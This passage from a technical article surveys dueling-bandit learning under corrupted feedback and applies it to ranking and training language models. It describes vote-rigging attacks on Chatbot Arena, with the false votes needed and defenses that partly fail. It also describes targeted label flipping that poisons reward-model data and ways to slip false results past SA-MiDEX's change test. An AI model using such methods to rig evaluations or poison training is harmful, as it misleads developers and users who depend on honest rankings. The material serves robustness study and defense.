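| W | already is | 0.025 |
| X | 0.15 | already is |
| Z | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Y | 0.55 | 0.48 |

With 1,000 duels of every pair, a shift of 0.15 means about 150 flipped results. Neither definition is consistently harder to attack.

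Averaging helps protect a Borda winner from an attacker who can corrupt duels between only one pair of arms. With 64 arms, reversing every duel between two of them moves each one's Borda score by at most 1/63, so the gap between them changes by at most 2/63. A Borda winner that leads by more than 0.032 is therefore safe from any such attack. A Condorcet winner, however, loses its status if the attack makes it lose to even one arm.

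But averaging also exposes the Borda winner to attacks on more pairs. False results between X and Y can change the Borda winner, though they can't stop W from being the Condorcet winner. If X's win rate against Y falls from 0.95 to just under 0.90, W's Borda score overtakes X's. The attacker needs to flip just over one in twenty of the duels between X and Y.

The evidence from real data is mixed. Jamieson and colleagues also tested MQ2008, a smaller search dataset whose Condorcet winner ranked second by Borda score. They removed one arm from MSLR-WEB10k before running their experiments because its Borda score was so close to the best. Near-ties can therefore be a problem for Borda learners too.

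Copeland and von Neumann winners always exist, but they offer limited protection against corrupted feedback. If an attacker makes W appear to win only 45% of its duels with X, W and X tie on Copeland score with two wins each, and the von Neumann winner plays W and X 40% of the time each and Z 20%. That is better than having no answer, which is the result under the Condorcet definition. But if the attacker makes X appear to beat every other arm, X becomes a false Condorcet winner and therefore also the Copeland and von Neumann winner. The attack on RUCB described earlier does this, so it produces the wrong answer under all three definitions.

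### New arms can change the winner without false results

The Borda winner depends on which other arms are in the list. With only W, X and Z, W has the highest Borda score, 0.575. Adding Y makes X the winner, although the preferences among W, X and Z haven't changed. Adding a second copy of Z to the four arms makes W the winner again, at 0.588 to X's 0.550. Someone who can enter new arms can therefore decide whether W or X wins without falsifying any duels.

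Copeland scores have a similar weakness when arms beat one another in a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three have a score of 1. Adding a copy of A gives C a second win and makes it the only Copeland winner. Dudík and colleagues consider this a major drawback because a learner choosing among many decision rules may have several that behave identically. The von Neumann winner avoids the problem by dividing A's share between the two copies. A Condorcet winner also remains the winner unless the new arm beats or ties it. An exact copy of the winner would tie with the original, leaving no strict winner.

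A Copeland winner can lose to an arm that isn't a Copeland winner. *MergeDTS* (2018) describes a set of MSLR features with two Copeland winners, each of which beats 30 other features. One of the winners beats the other but loses to a feature with a lower Copeland score.

### What Borda costs when preferences change

The guarantees for Borda are weaker when preferences can change arbitrarily from round to round. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, measure regret against the arm with the highest total Borda score over the whole run, and prove that the best possible regret is on the order of K^(1/3)T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The corresponding rate for a Condorcet winner is √(KT), but Akash and colleagues state it only for the case where the same arm beats or ties every other arm in every round.

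The difference arises because a Borda learner may have to duel poor arms to compare good ones. In the four-arm example, X is ahead of W only because it does much better against Y. A learner can't discover this from duels between X and W, so it has to play Y, whose Borda score is 0.25 below the best.

A rough calculation gives both rates. Suppose two good arms differ by ε in Borda score, and the difference shows only in their duels with a poor arm:

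1. Finding the better arm takes on the order of 1/ε² duels, and each adds a fixed amount to the regret, because the poor arm takes part.
2. Not finding it adds up to ε per round, or εT in total.
3. The learner does worst when these costs are equal, at ε = T^(−1/3). Both are then on the order of T^(2/3).

When the learner can compare the two good arms directly, each duel adds only about ε to the regret, so the first regret term falls to 1/ε. The two terms are then equal when each is √T. With K arms, the same calculation adds the factors K^(1/3) and √K.

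Saha and colleagues reach the Borda rate with an algorithm called Dueling-EXP3. It draws both arms from the same distribution, which favors arms with high estimated Borda scores, and makes a fixed share of its draws uniformly at random. Its regret is at most 6(K ln K)^(1/3)T^(2/3), or about 106,000 for four arms and a million rounds. Picking arms at random in the four-arm example would give a Borda regret of about 100,000, so the guarantee is useful only for longer runs. Versatile-DB's corresponding bound, measured against a fixed arm, is about 8,000.

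Corruption adds less to the Borda bound than to Versatile-DB's, though Versatile-DB's total bound is still far lower. If the attacker acts before the learner chooses, one changed result moves a Borda score by 1/(K − 1), so C changes, counted over all pairs, add at most 2C/(K − 1) to the Borda bound. In the example, 1,000 changes add at most 667.

Stable preferences reduce the regret of learning the Borda winner, but it remains higher than in ordinary bandit problems. Saha and colleagues show that if one arm's average Borda score always stays at least Δ ahead, regret is on the order of K/Δ², apart from logarithmic factors, and can't be much lower. In ordinary bandit problems, it is on the order of K/Δ. X leads W by 1/60, so 1/Δ² is 3,600 and 1/Δ is 60.

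This extra regret comes from Borda's averaging, not from changing preferences as such. Dudík and colleagues use two copies of a bandit algorithm that duel each other, as Versatile-DB does, and measure regret by how often any fixed arm would have beaten the arms the copies played. This regret grows only with the square root of T, apart from logarithmic factors, even when preferences change and no arm is a Condorcet winner.

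The T^(2/3) rate also depends on counting both arms in a duel toward regret. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (Hilgendorf, 2018) uses weak regret, which counts only the better arm, and proves a Borda bound of order √(KT log K). A food-delivery service, for example, can then test its best arms against random opponents while adding little regret.

### How SA-MiDEX detects a change

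A learner that always prepares for changing preferences pays for it even when they are stable. SA-MiDEX, which Akash and colleagues introduced alongside MetaDueling, starts by assuming that preferences are stable and switches strategy if they seem to change:

1. It duels every pair in turn and records each pair's win rate as a fixed baseline.
2. It then takes the remaining candidates in turn, duels each against a random opponent, and discards a candidate once its Borda score is clearly below another's. When one candidate is left, it plays that arm against itself.
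3. With a probability that falls over time, it duels a random pair instead, so that it can still notice changes.
4. For each pair, it compares the wins since the baseline with the number the baseline predicts. If they differ by more than τ(√n + 1) after n further duels, it permanently switches to a version of Dueling-EXP3.

The √n allows for random variation, while a lasting change in the win rate adds a difference proportional to n. For stable preferences, the stated regret bound is on the order of K² log(KT) + K log² T + Σ K log(KT)/Δ², where Δ is each arm's gap in Borda score. For changing preferences, it is on the order of K√(T log(KT)) + K^(1/3)T^(2/3)(log K)^(1/3).

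The test detects changes in the results, so it can miss false results that stay consistent. An attacker who falsifies a steady share of results from the first round makes the baseline false too, so later results agree with it. An attacker who starts later can stay below the threshold. With four arms and a million rounds, τ is about 21.5. An attacker could wait until the baseline is set and then raise W's win rate against X from 0.55 to 0.60, which makes W the apparent Borda winner. Ignoring noise, the test would need about 187,000 duels between W and X to detect this, but only about 167,000 take place in the whole run.

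Uncorrupted results can also trigger the switch. The baseline never improves after step 1, and any error in it adds a difference that grows with n, while the threshold grows only with √n. With four arms and a horizon of ten million rounds, the baseline contains 544 duels per pair, so a typical error is about two percentage points. W and X are so close in Borda score that the algorithm keeps both throughout the run and plays millions of further duels. If the test counts all of these, as the pseudocode indicates, the chance of a false alarm is about 90%. Akash and colleagues state that false alarms are extremely unlikely, but that can't be true when near-ties prolong the search this much. After a false alarm, SA-MiDEX uses the slower strategy for the rest of the run, even though preferences never changed.

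## Do these results carry over to training and ranking language models?

Only some of these results carry over. The algorithms described so far repeatedly duel arms from a short, fixed list. A language model can give countless responses to countless prompts, so a learner seldom compares the same two responses twice. Researchers prove results in this setting by assuming that known features of each response determine a hidden score, and that the scores set the win probabilities. Most systems that rank or train language models also use hidden scores, but few choose their own duels or look for a Condorcet winner.

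### When features replace the list of arms

In a *contextual dueling bandit*, each round begins with a context, such as a prompt, and the learner picks two possible responses to compare. Di and colleagues describe each response by d numerical features. The response's score is a weighted sum of these features, with weights that the learner doesn't know. The chance of winning a duel depends only on the difference between the two scores. If a logistic curve turns that difference into a probability, this is the Bradley-Terry model with scores built from features.

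For each prompt, the response with the highest score beats all the others, so it is the Condorcet winner by assumption. The learner can find it without comparing every pair, because it only has to estimate d weights.

Di and colleagues simulated 32 options with five features, each with two possible values. There are 496 pairs of options but only five weights, one for each feature. A duel between two options that differ only in the first feature gives information about that feature's weight, and so about all 256 pairs that differ in that feature.

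A single false result also shifts the estimated win probability for all 256 pairs. In the four-arm example, false results between X and Z can't make W lose to any rival, but with shared features, false results between two poor options can make the best option look worse.

The hidden-score assumption can also lead to the wrong arm even when nobody corrupts the feedback. If every pair in the four-arm example has the same number of honest duels, fitting Bradley-Terry scores ranks the arms by their total wins. X comes first, as it does by Borda score, and the fitted scores predict that X beats W slightly more than half the time, although W actually wins 55% of their duels.

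### How RCDB limits the effect of a flip

In each round, RCDB, the algorithm that Di and colleagues designed for attacks after the choice, does the following:

1. It estimates the feature weights from all past results, counting some results more than others.
2. It picks the pair with the highest total of two estimated scores, plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between them.
3. It sees the result, which may be false.
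4. It gives the result an importance of min(1, α/u), where u measures how uncertain the learner was about this pair's score difference and α is a setting.

The importance in step 4 depends only on the pair, so true and false results count equally, and the step doesn't try to detect the false ones.

With this rule, each flip adds at most α to the estimation error, on the scale the proof uses. C flips therefore add at most αC, and setting α in proportion to 1/C keeps that limit the same for any C. But the rule also gives less weight to uncorrupted results in unfamiliar directions, so the learner needs more of them.

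The slowdown can be large. Suppose that, in the simulated problem with 45 flips and the theorem's settings, every duel is between two options that differ only in the first feature. The first result then has an importance of about 0.21, and a result counts in full only after about 640 duels.

### Why the cost is d times C

RCDB's regret is on the order of (d√T + dC)/κ, and Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better on every problem of this kind. To prove this for the dC term, they use d options, each with its own feature. One option wins 75% of its duels, and the others are evenly matched with each other.

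Each option has its own feature here, so d equals the number of options, K. The attacker replaces the results of the best option's first C duels with coin tosses. Each round involves two options, so after dC/4 rounds at least half of the options have taken part in fewer than C duels. If the best option is among them, the learner has seen only coin tosses for it and can't tell it from the rest. By then the learner's regret is on the order of dC, which matches the KC that Wang and colleagues found for numerical rewards when the attack comes after the choice.

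The constant κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns score differences into win probabilities. When one response is far better than another, it wins nearly every duel. The curve is almost flat there, so a small error in the win rate means a large error in the score. For the logistic curve with scores between −B and B, 1/κ is at least e^(2B) + e^(−2B) + 2, which is about 57 when B is 2 and about 22,000 when B is 5.

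A second algorithm, RCDB-S, estimates the slope separately for each pair and so removes κ from the √T term. It can't remove κ from the corruption term, because an attacker who sees each pair can choose to flip the results of lopsided duels, where the slope is smallest.

### Known and unknown C

RCDB must be given an upper limit on the number of flips in advance. Di and colleagues note that its regret stays near-optimal even when C is on the order of √T, because the dC term is then of the same order as the d√T term that the learner would have without any flips.

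A limit of √T flips is a smaller share of the feedback as the number of rounds T grows. It allows about 45 flips in 2,000 rounds (about 2%) but only 1,000 in a million (0.1%). By the theorem of He and colleagues described earlier, a learner that isn't told C can't tolerate many more flips without giving up near-optimal regret on honest feedback.

The four simulated attacks described earlier used about √T flips. Averaged over ten runs, RCDB had lower regret than three other algorithms under every attack, even though Di and colleagues tuned the other three for each attack. In another test, they flipped the first C results, with C from 20 to 200 (at most a tenth of the run). Regret rose roughly in proportion to C for all the algorithms, and RCDB's stayed the lowest.

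These results add evidence beyond the theorem, whose bound is too loose to be useful at this size. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is about 25,000, while the largest possible regret in 2,000 rounds is 16,000. But the simulation favored RCDB because the algorithm received the true number of flips and the hidden scores were sums of the five features. With real responses, nobody knows the number of flips or whether the scores are sums of the features.

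### Raters whose errors fade

Human raters may make errors because they lack practice. Cheng and colleagues ask whether such errors, which fade as a rater gains experience, are easier to handle than a deliberate attack.

In their model, the options form a continuous range, and the rater's satisfaction has a single peak. In round t, the rater misjudges the difference between two options by at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, the largest possible error falls to a tenth of its initial size by round 100 and to a hundredth by round 10,000. Over T rounds, the errors add up to at most the order of T^ρ. This kind of error slightly changes the chance of each result, whereas a flip reverses the result.

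Cheng and colleagues prove that when feedback errors fade over time, any learner can face regret on the order of d√T or T^ρ, whichever is larger, even if it knows ρ. Earlier lower bounds for arbitrary corruption with the same total have the same form. Cheng and colleagues say only that this "hints" that fading errors are no easier, because the earlier bounds come from different models.

The RoSMID algorithm matches this limit up to logarithmic factors when given ρ. It keeps one current option rather than estimating a score for each, compares that option with a nearby one in a random direction, and uses the result to decide which way to move. It takes smaller steps when ρ is larger, so each misleading answer moves it less. Over a million rounds, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.75 makes the steps about 32 times smaller.

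If nobody knows how large the errors are, the user has to choose the step size without that information. Cheng and colleagues make steps proportional to T^(−a), where a is at least 1/2 and below 1. Smaller steps let RoSMID tolerate more error but raise its regret on honest feedback. In a million rounds, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of dimensions:

| a | Regret on honest feedback, at least | Total error it can tolerate, below |
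|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| 0.7 | 15,800 | 126,000 |
| 0.9 | 251,000 | 501,000 |

"Tolerate" here means only that regret per round still falls toward zero. The figures in the middle column are for the worst-case problem, and the proof covers only RoSMID. Cheng and colleagues prove a similar tradeoff for the older method of Yue and Joachims, which also moves step by step toward preferred options. They leave open whether another algorithm could avoid the tradeoff.

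In simulations with five dimensions and 100,000 rounds, RoSMID's regret grew more slowly than T^ρ when ρ was between 0.5 and 1 and the algorithm was given its value. When the algorithms weren't given ρ, RoSMID did best, though Sparring, an older method with no guarantee in this setting, did about as well. The raters were simulated, so these tests don't show how quickly real raters' errors fade, and the errors might not fade at all if a company keeps hiring new raters.

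### Late results as well as false ones

Feedback can also arrive late, and some features of an option may become known only after the choice. For example, a customer's opinion of a restaurant depends on how hot the food is when it arrives. Oh combines late results, late features and flipped results in one model.

Delay makes false results more dangerous because each result that has arrived has more influence while most are still pending. A standard analysis produces a regret term that multiplies corruption by delay. Oh's RCDP-UCB algorithm avoids this by using RCDB's rule to set each result's weight when it chooses the pair, counting duels whose results are still pending. An attacker therefore can't increase one result's weight by delaying others.

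Excluding the regret from learning to predict the late features, the regret is on the order of d(√T + C + D). D is the average delay if delays are random, or the square root of the total delay if an attacker controls them. The algorithm doesn't need the type of delay as an input, but its tuning uses both C and D. Oh also proves a lower bound for the case without late features that includes d√T + dC, so RCDP-UCB has the best possible dependence on corruption. The term for attacker-controlled delays may be too large by a factor of √d.

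The main tests ran for 2,000 rounds with ten options, 25 flips and delays that averaged 100 rounds when they were random. In the bound, √T is then about 45, C is 25 and D is 100, so delay contributes the most. RCDP-UCB generally had lower regret than RCDB and three other algorithms. Further tests by Oh used real data from public classification datasets, including one of spam emails, but the comparisons came from treating one class of item as better than another, not from human preferences.

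Oh warns that such methods could filter out legitimate minority opinions as noise. RCDB's rule carries a similar risk because it gives the least weight to results on unfamiliar kinds of comparison, whether those results are false or merely rare.

### Which systems choose their own duels?

Di and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Oh all mention language-model training as a reason for their work, but none trains a language model. Whether their theorems apply to a real system depends on who picks the pairs and what the system does with the results.

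Chatbot leaderboards and reward models are the most common uses of comparisons in ranking and training language models. A reward model learns from people's comparisons to score responses, and developers then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. Leaderboards and reward models both usually fit Bradley-Terry scores to previously collected votes.

Two other uses are closer to a dueling bandit. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) treats training a language model on preferences as a contextual dueling bandit, in which the prompt is the context and the learner picks two responses to compare. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) also treats choosing a prompt as a dueling bandit, in which the arms are alternative prompts for the same task and another language model judges which prompt produced the better output.

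| System | Who picks the pairs | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot leaderboard | the platform, largely at random | a ranking by fitted scores |
| Reward model | whoever collected the comparisons | a score for every response |
| Preference training as a bandit | the learner | preferred responses to each prompt |
| Prompt selection as a bandit | the learner | the Condorcet winner, or a substitute if there is none |

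### False votes on a chatbot leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, a user writes a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. In early 2025, two groups measured how many false votes it would take to change the site's rankings. Both worked on offline copies of the leaderboard.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated an attacker who votes only when the target model seems to be one of the two, and who recognizes it 95% of the time. The targets included five leading models of 2024. These are some of the results for four of them:

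| Target model | Change in rank | Votes it already had | False votes needed | Comparisons viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 4th to 5th | 19,307 | 163 | 10,000 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 1st to 2nd | 14,514 | 557 | 35,000 |
| gemini-1.5-pro-exp | 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| claude-3-5-sonnet | 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The false votes equal about 1% to 7% of the votes each model already had. An attacker must view around 65 comparisons for each false vote, because the platform picks the pairs and the target seldom appears. Limiting how often one person can vote is therefore a useful defense.

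Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker can promote a target model without waiting for it to appear in a comparison. All the scores are fitted together, so a vote between any two models can change a third model's score. They added 20,000 false votes to about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, an increase of a little over 1%. The target rose by about four places on average when the attacker voted only on comparisons that included it, and by about ten when the attacker also voted on other comparisons.

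In one test, the target model rose five or six places even though it appeared in none of the new comparisons. This is the clearest measured example of a false result spreading through hidden scores. If the leaderboard were based on finding the Condorcet winner directly, votes between other models couldn't change whether a model beats all its rivals.

The targets in most of these tests were not near the top. In the tests that varied the attacker's knowledge, the target began in 92nd place, so a gain of ten places doesn't show that an attacker could make a weak model the leader. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models and about 23,000 votes, the attacker had to guess which models it was seeing. Of the two main versions of the attack, one gained about five places on average and the other about three.

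### How the safeguards did

Min and colleagues tested several defenses on their copy of the leaderboard. Suspending users who kept repeating the same vote removed about 80% of the gain from one simple attack. Checks for unusual voting patterns caught some attacks and missed others. Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes against strong favorites, though this throws away honest votes too. At the strictest setting, which ignored any vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, the target model still rose by six or seven places, compared with nine or ten at the mildest setting.

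Adding 100,000 honest votes from other users did little to undo the damage, reducing the target's gain by about one place at most. That isn't surprising, since the attacker's votes were already competing with about 1.5 million earlier ones.

Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, limits on voting rates and detection of malicious users when researchers reported the problem in August 2024. Working with them, it began adding logins and a test to tell people from bots. Their paper, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, concludes that the defenses substantially raise the cost of an attack. In a note included in the paper, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the rankings.

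### Why the bandit theorems don't describe this attack

An efficient dueling bandit stops testing an arm that appears to be losing, so an attacker can keep it from choosing the best arm by flipping only about log T comparisons. A leaderboard keeps showing all its models, so honest votes continue to arrive on a model the attacker has pushed down. To maintain the false ranking, the attacker has to add votes in proportion to the honest ones, as with the learner described earlier that reserves a fixed share of its rounds for testing.

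False votes on a leaderboard are added to the real ones, whereas the theorems count comparisons whose results were flipped. An added loss reduces a model's lead over a rival by one, while turning a win into a loss reduces it by two.

Switching to a robust bandit algorithm wouldn't automatically protect the platform. Voters see both responses before voting, so a dishonest voter attacks after the algorithm has chosen which responses to compare. The guarantees for Winner Isolation With Recourse and Versatile-DB don't cover such attacks. RCDB's guarantee does, but only if the features are known and the number of false votes is limited.

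### A first place that depends on a few votes

A ranking can depend on very few votes even without an attacker. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines how few votes must be removed to change the top of a leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena data, removing 0.003% of the votes changed the top-ranked model. That is one or two votes in a set of 50,000, which is about the size of one set tested in the paper.

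Trying every possible subset of votes would take far too long, so the method estimates how much each vote affects the difference between two models' scores, removes the most influential votes, and then fits all the scores again. Because of this refit, every reported change of ranking is real. The method can miss other changes, though, so a leaderboard that passes the test might still be fragile.

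The votes the researchers removed weren't necessarily false. Removing them showed how narrow the lead was, and the researchers found that a ranking's fragility depends on the margin between scores. A lead that two votes can erase is close to a tie, so a user who picked the second-placed model would lose almost nothing. The regret would be like that of settling on an arm that the winner beats 50.1% of the time. The difference may matter much more to the model's developer, because first place brings publicity.

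Huang and colleagues found most of the leaderboards they tested to be fragile in this way. Rankings from MT-bench were notably more stable, probably because it uses expert raters and carefully written questions. Replacing people with language-model judges did not consistently make rankings more or less stable.

### Training on comparisons someone else collected

A reward model has the same structure as a leaderboard, but it scores responses instead of models. It doesn't choose the comparisons it learns from, and training fits its scores to all of them. Falsifying labels before training therefore can't make the model stop collecting honest data on a good response. The argument that an attacker can mislead a low-regret learner by corrupting only a few comparisons doesn't apply here, because it depends on the learner cutting off that data.

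A small share of false labels could still matter if they all concern the same subject. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, of which 1,000 are about one topic, and raters there prefer one style of answer 55% of the time. Reversing 100 of the labels that favor that style, or 0.1% of the dataset, would make the other style the apparent favorite on that topic. The reward model might not learn this false preference, because its scores also depend on the other 99,000 comparisons. Training on those could correct the error or spread it to other topics.

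A system that picks its own comparisons during training, as in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, is more exposed to the problem in the theorems. If false results make a good kind of response look poor, the learner may stop including it in comparisons. A direct test would falsify some comparison results while such a system is training, then stop falsifying them and measure how long the system takes to recover.

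### When the judge is a language model

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* fits the dueling bandit framework most closely. To compare two prompts, the system runs both on the same randomly drawn input and has a language model judge which output is better. The probability that one prompt beats another is the share of inputs on which the judge prefers the first prompt's output. A Condorcet winner is a prompt that beats each of the others on more than half of the inputs.

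The judge's preferences are only a proxy for the real goal, good performance on the task. Min and colleagues note that language-model judges can favor longer answers or answers in a particular position.

Such a judge has the same effect as the biased raters described earlier, and its errors continue for as long as the system runs. C then grows in proportion to the number of duels, so a regret bound that includes a multiple of C guarantees little. Checking some of the judge's verdicts against correct answers or careful human ratings could reveal the bias.
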